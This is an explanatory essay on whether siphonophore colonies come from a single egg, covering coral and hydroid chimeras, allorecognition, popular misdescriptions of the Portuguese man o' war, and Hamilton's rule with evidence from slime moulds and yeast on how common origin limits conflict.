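Chang and colleagues also estimated kinship, the chance that a gene copy drawn from one polyp matches one drawn from another through shared descent. Kinship is half of relatedness, so clones score 0.5, full siblings 0.25 and unrelated polyps 0. The average within a colony was 0.264, which corresponds to a relatedness of about 0.53, compared with 1 in a pure clone. Most colonies also had some pairs of polyps with a kinship of about 0, as low as between polyps from different colonies.

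These differences are much greater than those caused by mutation within a clone. Two random copies of the *Ectopleura* genome differ at roughly one base in 500 to one in 1,250, depending on the location. The calculation for *Nanomia* gave one in 17 million for two cells in the same colony. Even if that estimate is wrong by a factor of a hundred, a study of siphonophore zooids should easily distinguish differences due to an unrelated founder from those due to mutation.

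The founders of a mixed colony might compete to supply its eggs or sperm. Chang and colleagues argue that such conflict is possible in *Ectopleura*, but they did not observe any. Hydrozoans keep making new germ cells from stem cells throughout life, so any polyp that joins the colony might be able to contribute. But the polyps in a colony are almost always the same sex, which suggests that only one germline is active. That evidence is limited because biologists do not fully understand what determines sex in hydrozoans. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare the genotypes of a colony's polyps with those of its offspring.

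Siphonophores never lost the ability to keep budding, so they do not need recruits to grow, and the example of *Ectopleura* does not make fusion likely in them. It does mean that the case for a single founder has to rest on observations of development. In *Nanomia*, a foreign zooid would also probably look out of place in the regular series along the stem. The man o' war's colony is too crowded for this check, and the layout would not reveal cells that had entered from another colony and mixed with the colony's own.

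### How often corals are mixed

Reef corals usually grow by budding, but some colonies are chimeras. Puill-Stephan, Willis and colleagues (2009), in *Chimerism in Wild Adult Populations of the Broadcast Spawning Coral Acropora millepora*, sampled up to eight branches from each of 124 colonies at two sites on the Great Barrier Reef and compared them at up to 12 microsatellites. Under their stricter criterion, which required at least two variants that the genotypes did not share, 3% of colonies were chimeras. Under a looser criterion, six colonies (5%) were chimeras.

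Even the stricter figure depends on how we interpret some small differences. In four of the six colonies, the two genotypes differed at only one of the 12 markers. Puill-Stephan and colleagues excluded differences that a single small mutation could explain, but a larger mutation could have produced some of the differences they kept. The other two colonies, 1.6% of the sample, had genotypes that differed at many markers, which is hard to explain except by fusion.

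The survey probably missed some chimeras. A colony 40 centimetres across has about 600 branches, and the researchers sampled no more than eight. They also avoided colonies of more than one colour. Puill-Stephan and colleagues cite much higher rates from surveys of sea squirts, about 9% for *Botryllus schlosseri* and between 3% and 61% for populations of *Diplosoma listerianum*.

Experiments by Guerrini and colleagues show how easily a survey can overlook a chimera. They let *Stylophora* larvae settle in clumps and fuse, then grew nine of the resulting colonies in the sea for up to 25 months. After two to six months, the boundaries between partners were usually invisible. When the researchers cut up the colonies and tested the pieces, only four of the nine still showed more than one genotype. In those four, the genotypes were intermingled through much of the colony.

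The other five may have lost one partner, or may have kept too little of it to detect. Guerrini and colleagues tested how sensitive their markers were by mixing DNA from different colonies in known proportions. In some combinations they could detect the rarer genotype when it made up only 5% to 10% of the mixture, but in others they couldn't detect it until it made up nearly half.

Afiq-Rosli and Duarte (2025), in *Adaptive Potential of Intracolonial Genetic Variability in Coral Populations*, conclude that chimeras are rare in corals and mosaics are more common. Puill-Stephan and colleagues found the reverse, with only one likely mosaic among 124 colonies. The methods probably explain the disagreement. Twelve microsatellites will miss nearly all new mutations, whereas Conn and colleagues used whole-genome sequencing and found mutations in all eight colonies they examined. The frequency of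 chimeras remains uncertain because few researchers look for them. Afiq-Rosli and Duarte found that about 6% of 2,483 coral genetics studies since 2000 dealt with clones or variation within colonies.

### How colonies accept or reject each other

Many animals that live attached to a surface can distinguish their own tissue from that of other members of their species, an ability called allorecognition. When two colonies touch, genes that vary between colonies determine whether their tissues fuse or one colony rejects the other.

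In the sea squirt *Botryllus*, whether two colonies can fuse depends on one highly variable region of the genome. Each colony has two versions of this region, one from each parent, and two colonies can fuse if they share at least one version. Otherwise they reject each other, with inflammation where they meet.

This rule favours relatives without requiring any direct measure of relatedness. Suppose one parent has versions A and B, and the other has C and D. Their offspring will be AC, AD, BC or BD, with equal probability. An AC colony shares no version with a BD sibling but can fuse with the other three types, so the chance that two siblings can fuse is three in four. The chance is much lower for unrelated colonies. If a population had 100 equally common versions, two unrelated colonies would share at least one only about 4% of the time.

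Under a rule of this kind, a colony will sometimes accept a stranger that happens to have a matching version. That might explain why, in the survey by Puill-Stephan and colleagues, one pair of corals had fused with a relatedness of only 0.03, while two neighbouring colonies with a relatedness of 0.08 were visibly rejecting each other. However, nobody has shown that *Acropora millepora* uses the same rule. Puill-Stephan and colleagues argue that corals must be genetically similar to tolerate each other for long, because the genotypes within their chimeras had an average relatedness of 0.65. But this average combines four pairs at about 0.9, which differed at only one marker, with the two clear chimeras, at 0.29 and 0.03. The survey has too few cases to show how similar two corals have to be.

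*Hydractinia*, a closer relative of siphonophores, also has allorecognition. Whether two of its colonies can form a lasting chimera depends largely on which versions of the genes responsible, known as *Alr* genes, they share. The conference report *Discoveries and innovations in cnidarian biology at Cnidofest 2024* describes Alberto Rivera's work on these genes in *Podocoryna carnea*, another hydrozoan from the group most closely related to siphonophores. Siphonophores may therefore have inherited similar genes, though finding them in the *Nanomia* genome would not by itself show that they still control fusion.

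Chang and colleagues suggest that *Ectopleura* accepts unrelated polyps because local populations vary so little genetically that polyps cannot distinguish their own tissue from unrelated tissue, not because the species lacks allorecognition. They did not identify any recognition genes in the species, so this remains a hypothesis.

### Contact in open water

Attached colonies grow across a surface where space is limited, so neighbours often cannot avoid touching. Contact between *Botryllus* colonies is common enough in nature that Chadwick-Furman and Weissman measured how often it happens in a Monterey Bay population. Once two attached colonies meet, they may stay pressed together, which gives their tissues time to fuse.

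Siphonophores probably meet less often, judging by how they live, but no study has measured this. The August count of *Chelophyes appendiculata* in the western North Pacific equals one colony per 2,000 cubic metres of water, which would put evenly spread colonies about 13 metres apart. Siphonophore larvae also drift, so they are unlikely to grow side by side the way coral larvae do when they settle in a clump.

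Real colonies, however, are not evenly spread. Munro and colleagues (2019) note that the man o' war has seasonal blooms and washes ashore in large numbers, so its colonies must sometimes be crowded together. Neighbours in open water may also be relatives. In *First Evidence of Inbreeding, Relatedness and Chaotic Genetic Patchiness*, Aglieri, Papetti and colleagues (2014) found that individuals of the drifting jellyfish *Pelagia noctiluca* were more closely related than chance would predict in at least three samples. If siphonophores also drift in family groups, the colonies that meet might be the ones most likely to pass a recognition test.

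Rare contact would make chimeras uncommon even if siphonophores had no means of rejecting each other. It would also weaken natural selection for allorecognition, so siphonophores could have lost the ability to reject strangers even though they rarely had the chance to fuse with them. *Nanomia* now breeds in culture, so biologists could test whether siphonophores have this ability by holding the cut stems of related and unrelated colonies together and seeing which join.

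## Why are siphonophores mistaken for several organisms that joined together?

A siphonophore's zooids grow as buds on a body that came from one egg, but popular accounts often describe them as separate animals that met and joined. Some of these accounts let readers assume that the zooids have different ancestors. Others correctly describe the zooids as clones and are wrong only about how they became attached.

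### What popular accounts describe

The clearest example is *Portuguese Man-of-War* (Benningfield, 2014), a radio script from the University of Texas Marine Science Institute. It describes the animal as "a collection of several different organisms that come together to make a single critter". The institute's current copy has the same wording, and a photo caption repeats the idea. "Come together" could just mean "cooperate", but the script never mentions an egg or a bud, and a listener new to siphonophores will probably picture separate organisms joining.

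In *Siphonophores*, a later script for the same programme, Benningfield correctly explains that the colony begins as one zooid and grows by budding, and that all its members descend from the same egg. Benningfield also calls the members siblings, which is slightly off because siblings usually come from different eggs.

Muir (2024), in *Occasional Paper*, a post on the group blog Crooked Timber, goes into more detail and makes a different mistake. Muir writes that a man o' war's egg starts dividing and soon "breaks apart into two and then more distinct embryos", which are genetically identical but grow into very different creatures and later "re-attach". Muir compares them to identical twins, one of whom grows into a head and the other into a headless body, before the two stick together.

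Muir is right about the genetics but wrong about the development. *Nanomia* embryos stay in one piece, and a passage Muir quotes later in the post makes clear that no observation supports embryo splitting in the man o' war. If the pieces developed separately, collectors would expect to find loose ones in the plankton, but the preserved larvae are single bodies with buds.

Two other popular articles describe the zooids as clones that later merge. Mental Floss' *10 Facts About the Portuguese Man O' War* correctly begins with a fertilised egg that buds into zooids, but then adds that the zooids can't survive on their own, "so they merge together into a tentacled mass". Taub (2025), in *5 Animals That Are Actually Colonies Of Tiny Creatures*, also calls the zooids identical clones, but says they group together because they can't live alone, and only then specialise.

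A man o' war's zooids can depend on each other to survive because they have been attached since they formed. Zooids that can't survive alone could hardly have lived separately until they found others to merge with.

NOAA correctly calls the zooids "genetically identical individuals" and clones, but that description doesn't explain how they came to be attached. It rules out unrelated members but is compatible with Muir's story of clones that separate and rejoin.

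The two mistakes have different consequences. If the zooids had different ancestors, a siphonophore would be a mixed-origin collective, like a lichen. If they separated and rejoined, it would still be a clonal collective, but it could lose its single origin much more easily, because pieces drifting in open water might attach to pieces from another egg unless they could recognise their own. A bud avoids this problem because it is part of the colony from the start.

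### "A colony of organisms"

The misunderstanding begins with a phrase that specialists use correctly. In their 2019 paper on the man o' war, Munro and colleagues describe zooids as "homologous to free living individuals", a claim about how the bodies evolved. Popular versions tend to drop the word "homologous". Discover Wildlife, for example, describes the man o' war as "a colony of thousands of different organisms". A zoologist can read that as a statement about body plans, but most people will take "different organisms" to mean organisms with different origins.

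The word "colony" can mislead readers because in ordinary English it suggests settlers or ants, which were separate bodies before they lived together. Gizmodo's *How Does A Creature Reproduce When It's Four Separate Creatures?* points out that the comparison with ants is weak, since an ant doesn't bud from its queen and no tissue joins it to its nestmates. It instead compares the zooids to conjoined twins, which is closer because conjoined twins come from one egg. But it then calls siphonophores "multiple organisms joined as one", which again suggests that the parts were once separate, even though its description of budding a few paragraphs earlier is mostly right.

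The word "individual" is just as ambiguous. In HowStuffWorks' *The Portuguese Man-of-war Is Not a Jellyfish and Packs a Nasty Sting*, the biologist Paul Bologna says that "individuals" release eggs and sperm into the water, and the article clarifies that he means whole colonies. Elsewhere in the article, he refers to "individual zooids". Catriona Munro, the first author of the 2019 paper, told HowStuffWorks that the colony, rather than each body within it, functions as an individual. She and Bologna agree on the biology, but a reader who missed the clarification could easily conclude that each zooid has its own parents.

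### Different bodies, same ancestry

People normally tell animals apart by how they look, and a swimming bell looks nothing like a tentacle, so it is easy to assume that such different parts have different ancestors.

Some popular accounts give numbers that make a man o' war sound like a few animals joined together. Muir counts "four or five separate animals", and Untamed Science's *Portuguese Man-of-War* describes "a collection of four separate polyps", with the tentacles as the "second organism". But Bologna estimates that a colony has hundreds to thousands of zooids. Four is roughly the number of *kinds* of part, which is how Discover Wildlife uses it, so the other two accounts seem to count each kind as one animal. Once all the feeding bodies count as one creature and all the tentacles as another, it seems natural to ask how the four creatures came together.

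Yet one genome can produce very different bodies. In *Life is not easily bounded*, an essay on what counts as an individual, Skillings (2017) gives the example of a garden full of caterpillars and butterflies, where anyone counting species has to group the young with the adults, however different they look. Doliolids, small drifting relatives of sea squirts, are a closer comparison to siphonophores. According to *Acquisition Of Polymorphism In The Chordate Doliolids* (2024), a single doliolid genome produces separate forms specialised for swimming, feeding, and asexual or sexual reproduction. The same ability has evolved independently in a few other groups of animals.

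Similar looks are no better as a guide to ancestry, as the mixed colonies of *Ectopleura* show.

Appearances have misled specialists too. Besides naming eudoxids as separate species, they made the reverse mistake with *Porpita* and *Velella*, two animals that live at the sea surface under a float, as the man o' war does. *Global Diversity and Review of Siphonophorae* recounts that zoologists treated these as typical siphonophores for decades, until studies of their larvae pointed to a different group of hydrozoans. DNA comparisons later confirmed this. It took evidence about development or DNA to correct both mistakes, which were about how to classify a species or a life stage, not about whether a colony's parts came from different eggs.

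### Lists of hard cases

Siphonophores often appear in lists of living things that are hard to count. In 2000 the philosopher Jack A. Wilson placed them with sponges, lichens, slime moulds and ant colonies, on the boundary between a colony and an organism. Skillings begins with how hard it is to tell where one siphonophore ends and another begins, then considers aphids and the microbes in the human gut.

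These groupings are reasonable because biologists need to count individuals, and all of these cases make that difficult. But they do so for different reasons, as two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show. In the early 1990s, biologists found that samples of a fungus from across a large area of Michigan were nearly identical genetically, and argued that the fungus was a single individual, weighing more than ten tons and over 1,500 years old. Other scientists questioned whether something so spread out was really one organism. A lichen, by contrast, looks like one thing but contains at least two species, so people may count one individual (the lichen), two (the partners) or three (the partners and the lichen).

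The botanist John Harper's terms, which the encyclopedia also explains, help to separate the two problems. A *ramet* is what looks like an individual plant, and a *genet* is the whole set of ramets that grew by cloning from a single origin. An aspen grove may have hundreds of ramets but only one genet. If we borrow these terms for animals, a siphonophore is one genet with many ramets, its zooids. This resolves most of the puzzle about how to count it, because "many" refers to the ramets and "one" to the genet. The terms are much less helpful for a lichen, since a fungus and an alga cannot belong to the same genet.

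Aphids can appear on such a list twice, for unrelated reasons. Skillings first discusses them because they can reproduce without sex, which led the biologist Daniel Janzen to argue in 1977 that a clone of aphids, all descended from one ancestor, is one individual even when scattered. Skillings returns to them later because their cells contain bacteria of separate ancestry that make nutrients missing from plant sap.

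Skillings does warn readers that partnerships between species are "quite different" from corals, hydrozoans and ant colonies, whose members belong to the same species, though he adds that these colonies also have symbiotic partners. This distinction is useful, but it can't settle questions of origin, because it groups ant nests, whose members hatch from many eggs, with siphonophores, whose zooids all come from one. *Forms of life* (Brandt, 2025), an article that connects biology with literary theory, lists clonal organisms, composite organisms and holobionts as separate forms of individuality.

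It is reasonable to list siphonophores with lichens because both are hard to count as individuals. A doctor might likewise list malaria and flu together because both cause fever, without implying that the same germ causes both. Readers go wrong when they assume that siphonophores and lichens are hard to count for the same reason, and conclude that a siphonophore must be a partnership between species because a lichen is one.

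### How far the mistake has spread

The mistake seems to be confined to popular writing. A brief search found no scholarly claim that a siphonophore's zooids come from separate founders, although it could easily have missed one. Nineteenth-century zoologists did argue about whether the swimming bells and bracts were repeated organs of one medusa or individuals in a colony, but a zoologist could take either side while accepting that all the parts budded from one larva.

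Even popular writers usually only imply the strongest version of the mistake. Benningfield's first script suggests separate origins without mentioning different eggs, while Muir, Taub and Mental Floss all accept that the zooids are genetically identical. We can't tell from these few pages how common the mistake is.

Readers can also correct this mistake quickly. When one commenter on Muir's post brought up human chimeras, Muir replied that chimeras and colonies are rather different, and another commenter pointed out that a chimera has several genomes while a man o' war has only one.

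### What we can infer from a siphonophore

A wrong description matters most when someone bases an argument on it. The two arguments below start from the same facts, but only the first is valid.

| | Valid inference | Invalid inference |
|---|---|---|
| What we know | A siphonophore's zooids differ greatly in form and work closely together. They all come from one egg. | The same |
| What someone concludes | Bodies from one egg can differ greatly and still work closely together. | Partners with separate origins can work closely together if each has its own job. |

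A siphonophore is enough to support the first conclusion, which needs only one example. It can't support the second, which is about partners with separate origins, because a siphonophore has no such partners. The second conclusion is still true, but the evidence for it comes from some lichens and corals. Similarly, anyone arguing that a mixed-model team of AI agents will cooperate would need evidence from groups with unlike members.

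Benningfield opens the first script with a light-hearted version of the invalid inference, saying that when it comes to getting along, "we could all take a lesson from the Portuguese ...". But people who need to get along usually have different parents and often want different things. A gastrozooid digests fish for the rest of its colony much as a stomach digests food for the rest of a body, so people can't learn about compromise from it.

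It would be equally wrong to conclude from a siphonophore that partners with separate origins cannot cooperate, since it contains no such partners. Nor can a siphonophore on its own show that its zooids cooperate because they come from one egg. They also share a gut and can't easily leave, and either might be enough to keep them cooperating. To find out how much a common origin contributes, we need both a reason to expect it to reduce conflict and comparisons with groups whose members are less closely related.

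## Why should a common origin reduce conflict?

A swimming bell in *Nanomia* propels the colony but never produces eggs or sperm, which come from gonads further down the stem. Swimming bells evolved from medusae, which do reproduce, so at some point natural selection must have favoured buds that did not reproduce. The usual explanation is that the gonads carry the same genes as the bell, so the bell's genes still reach the next generation. This explanation depends on how closely related the bell and the gonads are.

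### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton published the general form of this argument in 1964. Selection favours a gene that makes its carrier help others at its own expense when

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the cost, measured as the number of offspring the helper loses. The benefit, *b*, is the number of extra offspring that the recipients of the help produce. Relatedness, *r*, is how much likelier than chance the helper and the recipients are to share the gene. It is 1 within a clone and 0 between unrelated individuals. Biologists call this kind of help altruism, but the word refers only to effects on reproduction, so it can apply to a cell or a swimming bell. (The rule is about genes that spread through reproduction, so whether it applies to AI models is a separate question.)

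Suppose an act leaves a colony member with one fewer offspring (*c* = 1) and gives the colony 1.5 extra offspring (*b* = 1.5). In a clone, *r* is 1, so *rb* is 1.5. This is more than *c*, so selection favours the act.

If the colony instead consists of two unrelated lineages of equal size that share the benefit equally, the helper's relatedness is 1 to its own lineage and 0 to the other, an average of 0.5. Then *rb* is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, which is less than 1. Selection works against the act, even though the colony as a whole would gain half an offspring.

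The same calculation works for other mixtures:

| Colony | Average relatedness | *rb* when *b* = 1.5 | Benefit needed if *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clone | 1 | 1.5 | More than 1 |
| Two equal lineages from sibling eggs | 0.75 | 1.125 | More than 1.33 |
| Two equal, unrelated lineages | 0.5 | 0.75 | More than 2 |
| Four equal, unrelated lineages | 0.25 | 0.375 | More than 4 |

Help that reduces the helper's own reproduction can still evolve in a mixed colony, but it has to benefit others more than it would in a clone. At the average relatedness of about 0.53 in *Ectopleura* colonies, the recipients would have to gain nearly two offspring for each one the helper gave up. A common origin doesn't guarantee cooperation, because even in a clone, selection would oppose an act that brought only 0.8 extra offspring for each one given up.

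To apply the rule to a swimming bell, imagine a bud that would produce 100 eggs (an invented number, like the others here) if it became a gonad. If it becomes a bell instead, the colony catches more food and its gonads produce 150 extra eggs. In a clone, those eggs are as closely related to the bell as its own would have been, so becoming a bell passes on more copies of its genes. In a colony of two equal, unrelated lineages, only 75 of the extra eggs would come from the bell's own lineage, so becoming a bell would pass on fewer copies. Each egg carries only half of its parent's genes, but this applies to all the eggs and doesn't affect the comparison.

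A gene that turned every bud into a bell would die out with its first colony. Selection can only favour a gene that all the buds carry but that turns just some of them into bells, which is possible because zooids can use the same genome in different ways.

### Clones and families

Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, defines two members of a group as being in conflict if the outcome that would best spread one member's genes differs from the outcome that would best spread the other's. By this definition, a clone can face difficult trade-offs without conflict. A siphonophore that grows more bells may have less food left for gonads, but the same balance of bells and gonads is best for the genes in both.

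Siblings can also satisfy Hamilton's rule easily. In a termite colony with one lifelong breeding pair, a worker is as related to its siblings as it would be to its own offspring (0.5 in both cases). Raising a sibling therefore passes on as many of the worker's genes, on average, as raising an offspring, and selection favours helping whenever *b* is greater than *c*, just as in a clone.

But the workers' genetic interests still differ over who should reproduce. If one worker replaced the queen, the new young would be its offspring instead of its siblings, and its relatedness to them would stay at 0.5. For the other workers, the young would be nieces and nephews instead of siblings, so their relatedness would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. Each worker would therefore have more copies of its genes passed on if it became the new queen than if another worker did.

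A siphonophore's zooids are clones, so the relatedness between any two of them is 1 and they have no conflict over which ones reproduce. A bud's genes do equally well whichever bud becomes the gonad. If the zooids were siblings, they could all gain from staying together and still compete to reproduce.

Hamilton himself predicted, in a passage quoted in Oxford University Press' *Organisms as societies*, that clones would show no competition except where it benefits the whole clone. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, describe such competition in developing fruit flies, where better-quality cells divide and replace weaker ones. They regard this as competition without conflict, since the weaker cells' genes also do best if the better cells take over.

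### When one gene differs

Even a clone gains mutations as it grows, and these can create conflict though they barely change the genome. This is because Hamilton's rule uses relatedness at the gene that controls the behavior in question. For most genes this is the same as relatedness across the genome, but not for a new mutation.

By the rough estimate given earlier, two cells in a *Nanomia* colony differ at only a couple of hundred bases. But suppose one of those differences stops a cell from doing its share of a job that reduces its own reproduction. The mutant cell avoids that loss and still benefits from the others' work. At the mutated gene it has nothing in common with the unmutated cells, so *r* is 0 and helping them would not spread the mutation, however much they benefited. The mutant's descendants will tend to spread through the colony, even though nearly all of their DNA matches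 that of the cells they exploit.

If the same mutation is instead already in the egg, every cell in the colony inherits it, so relatedness at that gene is 1 and the mutants have no cooperating cells to exploit.

Biologists use the word "cheat" for a lineage that benefits from cooperation without contributing its share, though the word implies no intention. Howe and colleagues give the example of *Pseudomonas* bacteria in long-term lung infections. The bacteria release molecules that collect iron, which any nearby bacterium can use. Mutants that stop making these molecules still get the iron, so they spread quickly.

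Cancer looks similar, but Howe and colleagues argue that it differs from most cheating because a tumour normally dies with the body it grew in, so selection cannot improve it over many generations. The exceptions are cancers that spread from one animal to another, as some do in dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams.

### The single-cell bottleneck

A single-cell bottleneck is a stage in the life cycle at which the whole organism is one cell. It limits cheating because each new body starts as a clone and because selection between bodies acts on selfish mutations.

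A selfish mutation can help a cell exploit the cooperative cells in its colony. If such a mutation has spread to 20% of a colony's eggs and the colony produces 100 young, about 20 will carry the mutation in every cell and about 80 won't carry it at all. The mutant colonies have no cooperative cells to exploit, so they compete poorly with the others.

The mutation would persist much more easily if the colony reproduced by shedding clumps of ten cells. If each cell had a 20% chance of carrying the mutation, about 89% of the clumps would contain both kinds of cell. The mutants in those clumps would have cooperative neighbours to exploit from the start. Real clumps would probably be less mixed, because neighbouring cells tend to be close relatives.

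Some human genetic disorders follow the same pattern. Howe and colleagues describe mutations that make sperm-producing stem cells divide faster. The mutant cells become more numerous as a man ages and contribute more than their share of his sperm. A child who inherits such a mutation has it in every cell, where it disrupts development.

Selection between colonies also requires colonies to pass on their traits. Zamani-Dahaj, Burnetti and colleagues tested this in yeast engineered to grow in clonal clusters (*Spontaneous Emergence of Multicellular Heritability*, 2023). They measured the size at which clusters broke apart to reproduce and the cell shape that largely determines it. In nearly all the mixtures of strains they simulated from these measurements, cluster size was more heritable than cell shape, because random differences between cells average out within a cluster. New clonal groups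 can therefore respond to selection straight away.

A common origin helps to solve a puzzle that Oxford University Press attributes to the biologist Leo Buss. Buss argued that bodies evolved ways to control conflict between their cells, such as setting aside the germline early. But selection between bodies had to be strong enough to produce these controls before any existed. If the first bodies were small clones, they had very little conflict to control.

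A siphonophore colony passes through this bottleneck every time it reproduces, even when it does so by releasing eudoxids. Like other hydrozoans, siphonophores probably lack the other protection, a germline set aside early in development. A mutation in a growth zone could therefore reach the eggs, but any colony that inherited it would have it in every cell.

### Slime moulds that come together

The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives as separate amoebae, which gather under harsh conditions to build a fruiting body. The cells that gather can come from different clones, so a common origin is not guaranteed. Some form a sterile stalk, and others become spores.

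In natural populations, the average relatedness within these groups is 0.98, according to earlier research that Howe and colleagues cite. At that level, selection would still favor the act in the worked example, since 0.98 × 1.5 is 1.47, so we should expect some cells to form a stalk. Yet some strains still cheat by turning more than their share of cells into spores.

One reason high average relatedness can leave room for cheats may be that relatedness varies between groups. In a hypothetical case, an average of 0.98 could mean that 96% of fruiting bodies are pure clones and 4% are equal mixtures of two unrelated strains. A strain that took more than its share of the spores only in the mixed groups would gain there and lose nothing elsewhere.

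Howe and colleagues argue that the remaining conflict has kept *Dictyostelium* from becoming permanently multicellular. That may be right, but a relatedness of 0.98 raises the benefit needed for altruism by only about 2%. Another possible reason is that the amoebae do well enough alone in good conditions to gain little from a permanent body.

### Comparing lineages

Testing whether common origin makes a difference in general requires comparing many species. *Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity* (Fisher, Cornwallis and West, 2013) compares 168 species from across the tree of life. In 149 of them, groups form when cells stay with their parent cell after division, which makes the group a clone. In the other 19, groups form when separate cells come together, and these groups may or may not be clonal.

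The researchers then asked which species are obligately multicellular, meaning they can complete their life cycle only as a multicellular body. Mammals are, but *Dictyostelium* is not, because it can live for many generations as single cells.

Nine of the 12 lineages with clonal groups had become obligately multicellular, compared with none of the five whose groups form when separate cells come together. If the way groups form made no difference, the chance that all nine would be among the clonal lineages would be about 1 in 110. This calculation treats the lineages as independent, but Fisher and colleagues also found a strong association when they accounted for the evolutionary relationships between species.

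Species with clonal groups also had about six times as many cell types and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells. On average, their groups contained about 100 times as many cells, and in species with sterile cells, those cells made up about three times as large a share of the group. The differences in group size and in the share of sterile cells were large but not statistically significant, because the traits vary widely and multicellularity has evolved independently only a few times.

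Fisher and colleagues inferred relatedness from life cycles rather than measuring it. Some groups in the "come together" category, like those of *Dictyostelium*, are nearly clonal, which should make the two categories harder to tell apart. That makes the differences they found more impressive.

A more serious problem is that the two kinds of lineage tend to come from different environments. *The evolution of multicellular complexity* reports that, in its data, all the lineages that became multicellular in water form groups by staying together, while two-thirds of those that did so on land form groups by coming together. Something about life in water might therefore have favoured complex bodies, regardless of how closely related their cells were.

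### Testing both routes in yeast

An experiment can avoid this problem by keeping both kinds of group in the same environment. Pentz, MacGillivray and colleagues made two strains of baker's yeast from the same single-celled ancestor (*Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles*, 2023). In the "snowflake" strain, daughter cells stay attached to their mothers, and pieces break off to form new clusters. In the "floc" strain, separate cells with sticky surfaces clump together.

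The researchers kept 20 populations of each strain for 24 weeks, or about 700 generations. Every day the yeast grew for 24 hours in a shaken liquid, then stood for five minutes in a small tube. Only the yeast at the bottom went into fresh liquid for the next day. The growth period favored cells that divided quickly, and the settling period favored groups that sank quickly.

At the end, Pentz and colleagues took one sample from each population and let it compete against its own ancestor.

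| Result after 24 weeks | Snowflake: cells stay together | Floc: cells come together |
|---|---|---|
| Settling speed when grown alone | 1.3 times the ancestor's | 12 times the ancestor's |
| Average advantage over the ancestor during settling | 28% | 3%, not statistically significant |
| Average advantage over the ancestor during growth | 5.5% | 24% |
| Populations with a clear advantage during settling | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

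(Elsewhere in the paper, the floc yeast's growth advantage appears as 30%.)

The floc yeast had become far better at sinking, but this hardly helped it against its ancestor, probably because the evolved cells also stuck to ancestral cells and carried them to the bottom. To check this, Pentz and colleagues measured how strongly each strain sorted into its own groups, on a scale from 0 (random mixing) to 1 (every group contains only one strain). Five samples of evolved floc averaged 0.06, while snowflake clusters score 1 because each is a clone.

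Staying together also has a drawback, because a useful new mutation is confined to a few clusters and can easily disappear by chance. Pentz and colleagues give an example with 100 mutant cells in groups of 50, where 1% of groups survive settling. The chance of losing all the mutants is 98% if they fill two clonal groups, but only about 36% if they are spread across 100 groups. Common origin made selection on groups more effective, but it did not make the yeast adapt faster overall. Over the whole daily cycle, the floc yeast improved by 15% and the snowflake yeast by 7%.

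The experiment also did not measure cheating directly. Fisher and Regenberg (2019) explain in *Multicellular group formation in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* how cheats could enter flocs. A protein called Flo1 makes a cell sticky by attaching to sugars on the surface of any yeast cell, including cells that don't make Flo1. Those cells can join the clump without using resources to make the protein. Another protein, Flo11, sticks only to cells that also make Flo11, and it keeps daughters attached to their mothers. Groups held together by Flo11 therefore tend to exclude cheats.

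The yeast results are also difficult to apply to siphonophores because the experiment can't separate the effect of relatedness from that of being unable to leave. Snowflake cells are both clonal and permanently attached, whereas floc cells are neither. Zooids, like snowflake cells, are both.

Slime moulds provide a better test of relatedness, because their cells come together whether or not they are clones. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* (Driscoll and Travisano, 2017) summarises an earlier experiment in which cheats spread and disrupted the fruiting bodies when different lineages could mix. But cooperation remained stable when the researchers regularly restarted the populations from single cells. In that case, a common origin protected cooperation even though the cells were not permanently attached.

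But mixing does not always destroy cooperation. In their own experiment, Driscoll and Travisano selected ten populations of another yeast, *Kluyveromyces lactis*, for fast settling over 60 days. Clonal clusters evolved in all ten, but single cells survived alongside them throughout. The clusters sink faster because they stick to one another, and single cells can stick to them too. Single cells gained nothing from settling alone, but their density rose by about a third when they settled with the clusters.

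The clusters could tolerate these free riders because clumping helped them more than the free riders hurt them. Normal clusters sank more than four times as fast as clusters whose stickiness the researchers had blocked. Each cluster was still a clone, so the free riders could attach to its outside but could not become part of its growth.

All this evidence concerns cells, not zooids. Hamilton's rule covers both, and Fisher and colleagues apply the same reasoning to asexual animals such as aphids. But none of these studies compared a clonal colony of zooids with a mixed one.

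### Animals without these protections

Howe and colleagues point out that many animals seem to do well even though they rarely pass through a single cell. If a common origin is so important, these animals should have serious internal conflict. *Hydra* usually reproduces by budding, so its young start with many cells. Some laboratory strains of the flatworm *Schmidtea mediterranea* have reproduced only by splitting for decades, yet they appear to function as well as sexual strains.

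Many animals also do not set aside a germline early in development. Sponges, *Hydra* and flatworms keep stem cells throughout life that can produce both body cells and germ cells. A selfish mutation that arises in an adult can therefore reach the next generation.

Conflict could arise within these animals, but biologists have rarely seen any apart from cancer. Howe and colleagues found only one animal, the sea squirt *Botryllus*, in which cells cheat after two bodies fuse. When its colonies fuse, some strains stop contributing to the shared body and survive only as stem cells in the blood and gonads. This fits the argument that a common origin reduces conflict, because the cheats and the cells they exploit come from different eggs. But few researchers have looked for cheating within animals that bud or split, so its apparent rarity there is weak evidence.

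Howe and colleagues suggest that a high potential for conflict may have arisen only after animals had become permanently multicellular. They reason by analogy with social insects. Ants, honeybees and their relatives evolved sterile workers in colonies where one queen mated with one male. Queens that mate with many males evolved later, when workers could no longer leave to found their own colonies. Relatedness could then fall without the colony breaking up. Similarly, the first animals may have been clones whose cells came to depend on each other, which would have let their descendants tolerate more genetic variation.

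Howe and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this reply. Budding, splitting and versatile stem cells are so widespread that the earliest animals may already have had them, in which case the potential for conflict was there from the start. They answer that the first animals probably had few cells and passed through a single-cell stage at least fairly often, which would have left little time for selfish mutations to arise and spread. This is reasonable, but it depends on inferences about animals nobody can observe.

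A later comparison casts doubt on the importance of a bottleneck in every generation. Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin (2024), in *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity*, examined 129 lineages of obligately multicellular organisms. Those with a strict bottleneck had no more cells or cell types than the rest. Lineages that set aside their germline early did have more cell types, mainly because of a strong pattern among animals. However, the explanation could be that an early germline makes development more flexible.

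These results don't contradict the 2013 comparison, because every lineage in the newer study forms its bodies by cell division. They suggest that once a lineage has permanent clonal bodies, it can become complex without returning to a single cell every generation. The study counted a species as having a strict bottleneck if no published work described budding or splitting, so it may also have missed some of the bottleneck's effect.

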